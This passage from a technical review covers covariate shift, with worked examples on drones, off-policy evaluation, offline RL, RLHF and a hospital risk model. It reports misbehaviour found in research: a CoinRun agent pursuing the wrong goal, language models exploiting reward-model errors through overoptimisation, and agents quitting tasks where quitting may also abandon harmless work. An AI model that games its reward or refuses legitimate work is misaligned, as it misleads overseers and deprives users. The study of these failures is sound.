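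The method works in rounds:

1. List candidate landings, from slow to fast.
2. For each candidate, predict the unexplained force and its standard deviation at every state along the path. The standard deviation grows where the candidate visits states that are rare in the data so far.
3. Convert the largest standard deviation into a worst-case departure from the planned path. Discard the candidate if this departure could break the safety limit, here a maximum vertical speed at touchdown.
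4. Fly the fastest landing that remains, add the new data, retrain and repeat.

Suppose the predicted standard deviation of the force is 0.1 where the source density (past flights) equals the target density (the planned landing), and 1 where there are no data. With the parameters held fixed, it is 0.30 where the ratio of source to target density is a tenth, and 0.71 where the ratio is a hundredth. Suppose also that the speed limit is 1, that a force error changes the touchdown speed by at most the same amount, and that the method allows for an error of one standard deviation. For a landing planned at a speed of 0.6 with a ratio of a hundredth, the worst-case touchdown speed is 1.31, so the method rejects it. Once slower flights raise the ratio to a tenth, the worst case is 0.90 and the drone may try the landing.

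Two theorems support this procedure. The first bounds the average squared error of the force predictions on a new path, but the bound is proportional to the largest importance weight, so it would be useless under a large uncontrolled shift. Here the developers can keep that weight small by choosing a path close to earlier ones. The second theorem shows that the drone's departure from its planned path shrinks exponentially until it is at most a constant times the largest force error. The constant depends on the drone's mass and the controller's settings.

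Liu and colleagues relied on a weaker guarantee in the experiments because the error limit is hard to calculate. They replaced the limit with a multiple of the predicted standard deviation, which is valid with high probability only if the true force follows the predicted distribution. The multiple was 1 for the drone and 0.5 for a simpler test with a pendulum in wind. Under a normal distribution, the true value lies more than one standard deviation from the prediction 32% of the time, and more than half a standard deviation 62% of the time. However, the method used the largest standard deviation on the whole path, which adds some margin where the standard deviation is smaller.

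In both tests, the method began with gentle movements and moved on to more aggressive ones without leaving the safe region. The drone landed faster than with any of the Gaussian process models that Liu and colleagues tried in the same procedure. Gaussian processes also become less certain away from the data, so the test compared cautious methods with each other. It included no importance-weighted baseline. The drone was also simulated, although the simulator's ground forces came from a neural network trained on real flights. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) uses the same kind of regression to plan exploration and also treats each exploration step as a covariate shift.

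### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Organisations often want to know how well a new policy would work before they use it, but their records show only the results of actions taken under an old policy. This is a covariate shift problem if the input is the situation together with the action, and the label is the result, or reward.

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 similar patients. The old policy gave treatment B to 2% of them, and the new one would give it to 60%. The probability that a given patient recovers after a given treatment stays the same, but the mix of patient–treatment pairs changes. The proportions match those in the driving example, so each record of treatment B has a weight of 30 and the effective sample size is again 55. The assumption that recovery probabilities stay the same fails if doctors chose treatment B for reasons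 that affect recovery but are missing from the records.

In a contextual bandit, each decision stands alone and the records show the reward only for the chosen action. One standard way to evaluate a new policy from such records is importance weighting. Another, the direct method, fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ordinary reward model with robust regression.

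When the old policy rarely took an action that the new one favours, the robust estimate relies mainly on the developers' base prediction. Suppose 70% of the clinic's patients recovered after treatment A, and 18 of the 20 who received B recovered. The weighted estimate of the new policy's recovery rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 90% = 82%. With a base prediction of 50%, a robust estimate that nearly ignored the 20 records would be about 58%. That estimate is cautious only because the base is low, since the same method would estimate 88% with a base of 100%.

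Guo and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the robust reward model is at most

m × C × (fitting error) + (1 − m) × H,

where m is the share of target inputs that the source covers at all, C is the largest weight, H limits the base prediction's squared error, and the fitting error shrinks with more data. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the base is 0.5, H is 0.25. The formula gives a useful limit for inputs with no coverage, where importance weights do not exist. It is less helpful where coverage is thin, since those inputs still count towards m and make C large.

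Guo and colleagues tested the method by converting nine UCI classification datasets into bandit problems, where the action was to name a class and the reward was 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. They combined old and new policies to create 360 conditions in which only the policy changed. In another 1,260 conditions, the mix of cases changed too. They scored each estimator by the squared difference between its estimate and the policy's true value, so the study directly compares conservative prediction with importance weighting.

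Robust estimators had the lowest error in more than 90% of the policy-only conditions and just over 72% of the general conditions. The share in the general conditions depended on whether the estimators had the true densities. The table shows how often each family of estimators was best.

| Family | Densities known | Densities estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary reward model | 148 | 265 |
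| Robust regression with the ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, policy ratio only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |

The last two families, which adjust for the shift, performed best in 78% of conditions with known densities and 68% with estimated ones. When the densities had to be estimated, adjusting only for the change of policy usually worked better than also adjusting for the change in the mix of cases. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the full ratio, which made training unstable.

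These figures overstate the case for caution alone. Each reward-model family also contained doubly robust estimators, which use importance weights. Guo and colleagues also counted a family's best member in each condition, which developers could not identify without knowing the policy's true value. In one-to-one comparisons, each of the two main robust families beat importance weighting in more than 70% of the general conditions, so weighting still won in a substantial minority.

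A smaller comparison is more informative about the effect of the shift's size. The old policy chose one class with probability 91%, 95% or 99% and divided the rest equally among the others. With ten classes and a new policy that gives 90% to its preferred class, the largest weight rises from about 90 to 162 and then 810. At 91%, robust regression with a weighted correction was better than robust regression alone in 30 of 36 conditions. At 95% it was better in 28, and at 99% in 18. The correction therefore helped at the two smaller shifts but had no advantage at the largest.

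Covariate shift holds strictly in the policy-only tests. It can fail in some of the general tests, where Guo and colleagues sampled one class more often. If cases from different classes look alike, this changes the probability that naming a given class is correct. The scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, although overestimating a harmful policy is usually more dangerous.

### Pessimism when learning from logs

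Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, and offline reinforcement learning does this from logs alone. It is especially vulnerable to chance errors because the learner looks for the action with the highest estimated reward, which may have few records and an average that is high by chance. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty that grows as the data become scarcer. For example, suppose treatment A succeeded in 70% of 900 cases and treatment B in all four of its cases. With a penalty of one divided by the square root of the number of cases, A scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 and B scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the policy chooses A. If B had succeeded in 90 of 100 cases, it would score 0.8 and the policy would choose it. The penalty matters more over a series of decisions, because an overestimate at a later step also raises the estimated value of the steps that lead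 to it. Long series are also difficult for importance weighting because it multiplies the ratios from every step, so ten steps with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024. The covariate shift assumption holds if the same action in the same situation has the same consequences as in the logs. Because offline learning collects no new data, a pessimistic policy may never discover that a rarely tried action is better.

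### Agents that ask for help

An agent that can call on a supervisor can also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how an agent can fail in this game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin placed at random, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Training with the coin in varied places made this failure less common.

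If the aim is always to reach the coin, the best action for a given screen does not change, so moving the coin is a covariate shift. But the standard training levels contain no screens with the coin in the middle, so importance weighting has no such examples to weight. The training data fit the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the random coin positions, what to do next. They measured how often the agent reached the coin at each rate of asking, over 1,000 levels. Under the simplest rules, the agent asked whenever its action probabilities showed too much uncertainty. Other rules used a detector that compared the current screen, or the agent's internal representation of it, with those from training.

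Every rule did better than never asking for help, but with the confidence rules the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall. These rules did clearly worse than asking at random moments, and the detectors did about as well as random. A rule trained on the test levels performed far better. With that rule, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. When Trinh and colleagues trained a similar rule on the agent's internal representation, the agent asked near ledges instead, regardless of the coin. They suggest that the agent had no internal representation of the coin, in which case no measure of its uncertainty could reveal that the coin had moved.

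Plaut summarises a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the supervisor took over for the rest of the level after the first request. This time, confidence thresholds beat the more elaborate detectors, which did no better than a rule that decided at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking with a small fixed probability at every step worked best. In both studies, asking at random during a level was better than using a confidence threshold.

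The random rule works because a level lasts longer when the agent has missed the coin. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, there is a 39% chance that it has asked by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. Easy levels end before it is likely to ask. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late. Neither study included importance weighting. Both measured how often the agent reached the coin and how often it asked for help, without counting some mistakes as worse than others.

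In an example that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and another to none, and an agent can't tell which is which without trying them. A mentor can solve this problem by demonstrating the right action. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help whenever its situation is too unlike earlier ones can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often. If the number of requests grew as the square root of time, for instance, the agent would ask 1,000 times in the first million steps and 10,000 times in the first 100 million.

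The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The second assumption is hard to meet in CoinRun, where moving a small yellow coin changes few pixels but completely changes the right action. When no mentor is available, an algorithm by Liaw and Plaut (2026) acts in situations close to familiar ones and takes a safe fallback action in distant ones. It acts in a wider region when it has more time to learn. Because the agent always falls back in the distant situations, it never learns whether any of them were safe and profitable.

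### Preference training for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. As the language model changes, its responses become less and less like the ones people compared. The scores keep rising, but the quality people would see in the responses stops improving or even falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

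Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimisation as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the preferred response. The language model's changes alter the inputs but not people's preferences between two given responses, so the assumption holds. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with importance weights. For a pair of responses a and b to a prompt s, the weight is

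[π_new(a | s) × π_new(b | s)] / [π_old(a | s) × π_old(b | s)],

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the original and current language models give to a response. The developers can calculate these exactly, so they avoid the usual problem of estimating densities. Overlap also holds in a formal sense, because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero.

The weights can still become very large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the current model gives each token in two 100-token responses a probability 5% higher than the original model did, the weight for the pair is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound assumes an upper limit on the weights and grows in proportion to it. In practice, they retrain the reward model only after many updates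 to the language model. Their method outperformed ordinary training from human feedback and several alternatives at summarising posts and answering chatbot users.

A pessimistic reward model would instead lower the score of unfamiliar responses. For example, developers could train three reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score. A familiar response with scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 would receive 1.9. An odd one with scores of 0, 3 and 5 has a higher average but would receive 0. This makes the language model less likely to exploit one reward model's mistakes, but it also penalizes good responses that happen to be unusual, and it doesn't help when all three reward models make the same mistake. Weighting is meant to make the scores accurate for the new kinds of responses the language model produces, rather than to discourage those responses.

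Ordinary training already includes a cruder form of caution, a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Ackermann and colleagues keep this penalty in their training objective, so their results show that weighting can improve on the penalty alone, but not how weighting compares with a pessimistic reward model.

Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats r = β log(π_new / π_old) as the reward, where the developers choose the constant β. Training minimises the log loss of predicting each preference from the difference in r between the two responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies the training objective of such methods by an importance ratio, capped to limit the variance.

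Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, use weighting for a different problem, in which the training comparisons do not match the intended use. They assume that developers also have a small set of comparisons from the target distribution. Estimating density ratios for whole texts would be very hard, so they reduce each comparison to its training loss or to the rewards r of its two responses. They then estimate the ratio between the target and training distributions of those numbers.

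Lodkaew and colleagues tested this weighting in three scenarios. In the first, the training responses were all helpful but some were harmful, while the target responses were all helpful and harmless. The second mixed science-fiction and science prompts to train a model that would answer science questions. The third mixed preferences from American and Indian culture to train a model for Indian users. Weighting raised the overall win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response, by about 4% over ordinary DPO. The gain was smallest in the cultural scenario, and performance declined as the shift became more severe.

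Overlap was good by design in these tests, because each training set already contained examples of the target type. If such examples made up half of a training set, no correct weight could exceed 2. Weighting then mostly filters out irrelevant examples, which is much easier than learning from 20 dark, wet pictures among 1,000. The tests also do not strictly satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because the method allows prompts, responses and preferences to change together, and preferences do differ in the cultural scenario. The results show that weighting can improve on unweighted training, but the tests did not include a cautious method.

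Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a cautious counterpart that applies DRO to preference training. Their uncertainty sets are based on either the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. They are concerned that preferences vary between regions and groups of people, which changes the relation between inputs and labels, so their problem is not strictly a covariate shift. Unlike Lodkaew and colleagues' method, DRO needs no sample from the target.

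### Language models that quit risky tasks

A language model's own probabilities may help it decide when to stop. Plaut describes an earlier test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of, say, 90% were not right 90% of the time. But on average the probabilities were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and more reliably so in more capable models. A threshold can therefore be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. If a model gave 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one, a threshold of 85% would separate them perfectly.

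Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested the simpler approach of telling models to quit when they could not act safely. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts through simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent sends the money to the first address when it has no instruction to quit, but stops and asks which one to use when it has detailed instructions on quitting.

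Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the standard instructions with a version that merely allowed quitting and one that listed when the agent must quit. Across 12 models, permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the detailed instructions raised it by 0.40. The detailed instructions lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 on average, but results differed greatly between models:

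| Model | Safety (standard / detailed) | Helpfulness (standard / detailed) | Tasks quit with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 / 2.22 | 1.05 / 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 / 1.87 | 1.16 / 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.96 / 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0% |

Average helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because some models rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. GPT-5 was safer with the standard instructions than nine of the other 11 models were with the detailed ones, and it was more helpful than any of them. Using a more capable model therefore improved safety more than caution did in most cases, although caution made GPT-5 safer still.

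The safety scoring favours quitting, since an agent that stops before using any tool has taken no risky action. Every task in the benchmark also has a hidden risk, so the results can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon harmless work. Plaut adds that the experiment does not separate the effect of quitting from that of reminding the model about safety, and plans a test with a reminder that doesn't mention quitting. The study is not a test of covariate shift, because it deals with ambiguous instructions rather than a measured difference between training and target inputs. It also has no importance-weighted baseline, and weighting could not have supplied the user's choice of address, which was missing from the bitcoin task.

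## How to choose a method for a given deployment

Developers can use six checks to choose between an unweighted model, importance weighting and a conservative method. The first two checks take little effort because they need only unlabelled inputs from the target. The later ones need knowledge of the application, and the last needs new labels.

An invented example shows how the checks work. A hospital wants to use a model that estimates the risk that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung. Another hospital, whose patients are younger on average, supplied 10,000 labelled records for training. The first hospital has unlabelled records for 2,500 of its own patients, and it can refer any patient for a scan. About 3% of its patients have a clot.

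### Check 1: overlap

Developers can test for a shift with the classifier they already use to estimate weights, which tells source inputs from target inputs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) describes the procedure. Developers train the classifier on some of the inputs and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs, half from each distribution. Without a shift, the accuracy should be close to 50%, and with 1,000 held-out inputs it would exceed 52.6% less than 5% of the time.

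To turn the classifier's output q into a weight, developers must allow for the sizes of the two training samples. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) gives the formula

w(x) = (number of source inputs / number of target inputs) × q / (1 − q).

With 10,000 source patients and 2,500 target patients, a patient with q = 50% has a weight of 4, not 1. Leaving out this factor of 4 does no harm if the developers later rescale the weights to average 1, but it makes any fixed cap or abstention limit wrong.

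The classifier can be highly accurate even when the shift does not matter. If the two hospitals record blood pressure in different formats, it can separate them perfectly even if their patients are identical. Developers should therefore check which variables the classifier relies on. They can also use the Detectron test, which *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) summarises. Like Rejectron, it searches for classifiers that agree with the deployed model on familiar inputs but disagree with it on target inputs. If such classifiers are easy to find, the shift could be harmful. The test needs no labels and works with fewer than 100 target inputs.

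When the distributions are far apart, the classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while the importance weights it produces are badly wrong. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. In its example, a classifier with the correct form and only one unknown parameter still gave an estimate far from the true ratio after training on 10,000 examples. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains that if two samples don't overlap, the classifier's coefficient can grow without limit, although the true coefficient is finite.

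Rhodes and colleagues found that the weights typically become hard to estimate when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats. For the normal distribution shifted by 3, the divergence is only 4.5 nats, but the effective sample size of 10,000 examples is already about one. Weighting can therefore fail long before the weights become hard to estimate. To estimate the weights more accurately, they create a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimate the ratio for each step and multiply the results. The weights are still just as large, however, so better estimates don't fix the small effective sample size.

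In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish thin overlap, where weights exist but may be enormous, from missing support, where they don't exist. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends inspecting a histogram of the logarithms of the weights. The histogram can reveal that one of these problems is present, but not always which one.

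In the hospital case, 200 of the 2,500 new patients (8%) are on dialysis, and none of the 10,000 source patients are, because the first hospital sent such patients elsewhere. Even if nobody knew about this policy, the absence of dialysis patients in 10,000 records would imply with 95% confidence that they make up less than 0.03% of the source. Their weight is then at least 0.08 / 0.0003, or about 270. The hospital should treat them as outside the source data whether or not it knows about the policy.

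Chen and colleagues explain that for such patients the data give only upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them depends on what else the developers assume. If the model is wrong about 5% of the other patients, its overall error rate is between 4.6% and 12.6%. The team therefore sets the dialysis patients aside and calculates weights for the remaining 92%.

### Check 2: effective sample size

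The mean squared weight for the remaining patients is 50, so the 10,000 records are equivalent to about 200 equally weighted ones. The team might overestimate this number if they calculate it from the source records, because the sample may lack the rare patients with large weights.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an extreme example. Suppose the source is spread evenly over a million points, and the target puts half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 10,000 from the source has a 99% chance of missing that one point. If it does, all the sampled weights are equal, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000 even though the sample misses half of the target's probability.

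They also proved that the estimated variance of a weighted average does not reliably show whether the sample is large enough. For any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that does not depend on how different the two distributions are. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes a common way this happens, in which the sample contains many examples with moderate weights but none with very large weights.

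The sample version of the effective sample size has further faults. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. In their examples, it was always too high when the mean shifted and sometimes too low when the spread changed. It also doesn't depend on the quantity the developers want to estimate. If 3% of patients have a clot, 200 effective records contain only about six clots. If a model detects 90% of clots, an estimate of that rate from six cases has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

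Three other calculations can reveal problems that the formula misses:

- **The average weight of target inputs.** This equals the mean squared weight over the source, and target inputs fall where the weights are large. For the normal distribution shifted by 3, 10,000 target inputs typically give an average of several thousand, which correctly implies an effective sample size of one or two. The calculation relies on accurate weights for target inputs.
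- **The largest weight's share of the total.** Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest requiring this share to be below a threshold such as 1%, averaged over repeated samples.
- **The shape of the upper tail.** *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and reports a number, k̂, that is higher when the tail is heavier. Estimates become unreliable above 0.7. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a stricter limit for small samples, 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.5 for S = 100 examples. In the normal example, k̂ would be about 1.

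The last two also fail in the example with a million points, because they use only the weights in the sample. In the hospital case, suppose the usual formula gives 600 effective records, but the average weight of the new patients is 50, which implies 200. The team uses the lower figure.

Effective sample size can also understate how accurate a weighted estimate is. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the sample size needed for an accurate estimate is often roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be far smaller than a calculation based on the variance of the weights would give. For 100 coin tosses with a 50% chance of heads in the source and 70% in the target, the divergence gives about 3,700 samples and the variance gives about 2.8 million. The 3,700 figure is only a rough guide, but a weighted estimate may still be useful when the effective sample size is low.

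### Check 3: whether the label relation has changed

Everything so far assumes that the same patient would have the same risk at either hospital. Nobody can test this assumption without target labels. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) notes that adaptation is impossible without some assumption about how source and target are related. One alternative to covariate shift is label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

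Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with clots and 20% of those without. If clots became twice as common, rising from 3% to 6% of patients, the share of flagged patients would rise from 21.8% to 23.6%. An increase in older patients could raise the share by the same amount without changing the risk for a given patient. The two cases call for different responses, because if clots are twice as common, a patient whose risk was 1.5% now has a risk of about 3%.

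The methods fail in different ways if this happens. The unweighted model still outputs 1.5%. Importance weighting does too, because its labels are out of date, and it is less precise because it relies on fewer effective records. The robust classifier's limit on log loss no longer holds, although its loss stays moderate wherever it predicts close to 50%. Methods that reject unfamiliar inputs, such as Rejectron, still make predictions because the patients resemble those in the training data. Weighted conformal sets stay the same size but may contain the true label less often than guaranteed. DRO helps only if its set of possible populations includes this change in the labels.

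*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) partly addresses such changes. It divides a shift into a systematic part, such as an older population, and a random part made up of many small differences in referral habits, recruitment and local practice. The random part can change both the inputs and their relation to the labels. Weighting can correct the systematic part. If developers also use weights to match the random differences in inputs, they add variance without correcting the random differences in labels. The method therefore treats the random part as extra uncertainty, which it reduces by pooling data from the two sites.

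Developers can estimate δ², which measures the size of the random part of the shift, from inputs alone. In the hospital case, the team first adjusts for age and other variables that clearly differ. For each remaining variable, it divides the difference in means by the standard deviation and squares the result. If these squares average 0.0025 and sampling error accounts for about 0.0005, δ² is about 0.002. The team should treat a variable as part of the systematic shift if it differs by much more than sampling error and δ² can explain. With 20 variables, the limit is about three standard errors.

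Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the method on pairs of sites where they could compare its estimates with the target outcomes. The data came from psychology replications at 25 laboratories, a second set of experiments at deliberately different sites, and incomes in US states. The method's estimates generally had lower errors than those of standard weighting methods, by up to 40% for one of the psychology hypotheses. Its uncertainty intervals were also more reliable, but still contained the true value too rarely for some states, including California and New York.

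One likely reason is that the method assumes δ² is the same for inputs and outcomes. If outcomes vary more than inputs do, a check based on inputs can't detect the extra variation. The method also estimates averages, such as the share of patients with clots, rather than individual risks. The hospital can use it to learn that its source records are less informative than they seem, but not to confirm that the model's risk estimate for a particular patient is still correct.

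### Check 4: specification

If the model is well-specified, the unweighted fit is the best choice in large samples. According to the University of Pennsylvania lecture, this assumption "rarely holds in practice", so the team should look for errors among the source patients who most resemble the new ones. Suppose the model predicts 12 clots among the 600 source patients over 80, but the records show 24, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The team then lets the effect of age follow a curve instead of a straight line, and the discrepancy disappears without any weighting.

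Developers can also compare the weighted and unweighted fits. Under covariate shift, both should approach the same parameters if the model is well-specified, so a difference larger than sampling error indicates misspecification. But with only 200 effective records, the weighted fit is so noisy that a small difference is only weak evidence that the model is well-specified.

Developers normally use cross-validation to choose between models. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation is biased and can favour overconfident models. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by its importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* shows that this removes nearly all the bias, because no model is tested on examples used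 to train it.

The variance remains, however. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) explains that the variance of the weights directly affects the cross-validation estimate.

Suppose two models disagree on 4% of the new patients, and one has an error rate one percentage point lower. If the disagreements are unrelated to the weights, the estimated difference has a standard error of

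√(0.04 × 50 / 10,000) = 1.4 percentage points,

so weighted cross-validation would choose the worse model about a quarter of the time. Without weights, 10,000 records from the target would give a standard error of 0.2 points.

Errors in importance-weighted loss estimates can also be lopsided. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, simulated a source that was narrower than the target. Most samples gave slight underestimates of the target loss, and a few gave large overestimates. The estimates were correct on average, but a developer with one sample would usually have been too optimistic. Underestimates were about twice as common as overestimates with two examples per sample, but the numbers were nearly equal by 32 examples. The shift was mild, with a mean squared weight of about 1.6, so the imbalance could persist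 in much larger samples when the mean squared weight is 50.

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance of the estimated loss by using a known property of correct weights, which is that they average 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a sample average 1.2, heavily weighted examples are probably over-represented, and the method adjusts the estimated loss accordingly. This adjustment led to better choices of training settings, but it can't help if the developers have already rescaled the weights to average exactly 1.

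### Check 5: the costs of errors and of the fallback

Suppose a missed clot is 50 times as harmful as a needless referral. For a patient with risk p, not referring has an expected harm of 50p, and referring has an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/51, so the hospital should refer patients whose risk is above about 2%.

At such a low threshold, a cautious prediction nearly always means a referral. If a robust classifier reports 50% for every unfamiliar patient, all of them would be referred. For 1,000 patients with a true risk of 5%, the total loss is 950 if everyone is referred and 2,500 if nobody is. If their true risk is 1%, the losses are 990 and 500, so referring everyone is worse. The team therefore needs a rough estimate of the risk for dialysis patients, from doctors or from studies elsewhere. If nobody has reason to think the risk is below 2%, referral is the sensible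 default.

The team should base each referral on the patient's average risk, after allowing for uncertainty. Referring anyone whose risk could plausibly exceed 2% would count the harm of a missed clot twice, because the 2% threshold already reflects it.

The cost ratio is a judgement. A ratio of 25 would raise the threshold to 3.8%, and a ratio of 100 would lower it to 1%. If few patients have estimated risks between 1% and 3.8%, the exact ratio hardly matters. The calculation also assumes that the scanner has capacity, because a referral that joins a long queue costs more than one unit.

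### Check 6: what a few target labels would settle

Target labels are valuable because they need no weights and can reveal a change in how labels depend on the inputs. If the model's losses are unrelated to the weights, Kouw and Loog's variance formulas imply that 200 labelled patients from the new hospital give about as precise an estimate of the model's average loss there as all 10,000 weighted source records.

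Random differences between hospitals reduce the value of the source records further. With δ² = 0.002, under Jin and Rothenhäusler's approach, the records are worth about 1 / (1/200 + 0.002), or 143 target labels, for estimating an average outcome. Without systematic shift, they would be worth 476. Adding source records could never raise either figure above 1/δ² = 500.

Suppose the team scans 400 randomly chosen patients who are not on dialysis. If the model is right that the overall risk is 3%, the scans should find about 12 clots. If the risk has doubled, they should find about 24, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the increase 87% of the time. The same test would miss an increase from 3% to 4% about three-quarters of the time. Most of the 400 scans would be needless, and together they would be as bad as missing about eight clots.

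For dialysis patients, it can take fewer labels to show that the risk of a clot is above 2% than to show that it is below 2%. If 5 of 50 patients have clots, the true risk is almost certainly above 2%, and the team can stop labeling and keep referring all dialysis patients. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2%, the team would need about 150 patients without a single clot. Even if the true risk were 1%, a sample of that size would have no clots only 22% of the time.

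The patients must be a random sample. If the hospital scans only those the model refers, it will never learn about clots among patients the model classifies as safe, and missing those clots is the most harmful error.

### Matching conditions to methods

The hospital can use different methods for different patients. Suppose 90% of the patients not on dialysis have weights of at most 10. Their effective sample size is at least 10,000 × 0.9 / 10 = 900, compared with 200 when the other 10% are included. That is enough for about 27 clots in a weighted validation, instead of six. The other 10% have weights above 10, so at most 100 source records resemble them, which is too few to check the model properly.

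A mixed design would use the model, with weighted validation, for the well-covered patients. It would refer the dialysis patients and the thinly covered patients, about 17% of the total, until target labels show which of them the model can safely assess. If the model still fitted older patients badly after the team improved it, weighted training on the well-covered group would be reasonable. *Stratified Learning* (2021) instead groups examples by their estimated probability of belonging to the source, which avoids giving a few examples very large weights.

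| Condition | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good overlap and no sign of misspecification | Unweighted fit | The source data may not reveal a misfit |
| Good overlap, a misfit that better modelling can't remove, and a large effective sample size | Importance weighting | Errors in the weights |
| Thin overlap and a safe, affordable fallback | Robust classifier or double weighting, with abstention | Too many referrals |
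| Good overlap for most inputs, poor for the rest | Mixed design: a model, weighted if necessary, where overlap is good, and abstention elsewhere | A badly chosen boundary between the two |
| Unknown target mix, but known groups | Group DRO | Harm to groups the developers left out |
| The label relation may have changed | Random target labels before relying on any of these methods | Too few labels to detect a small change |
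| No safe fallback | The most accurate model available, with more target data | Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs |
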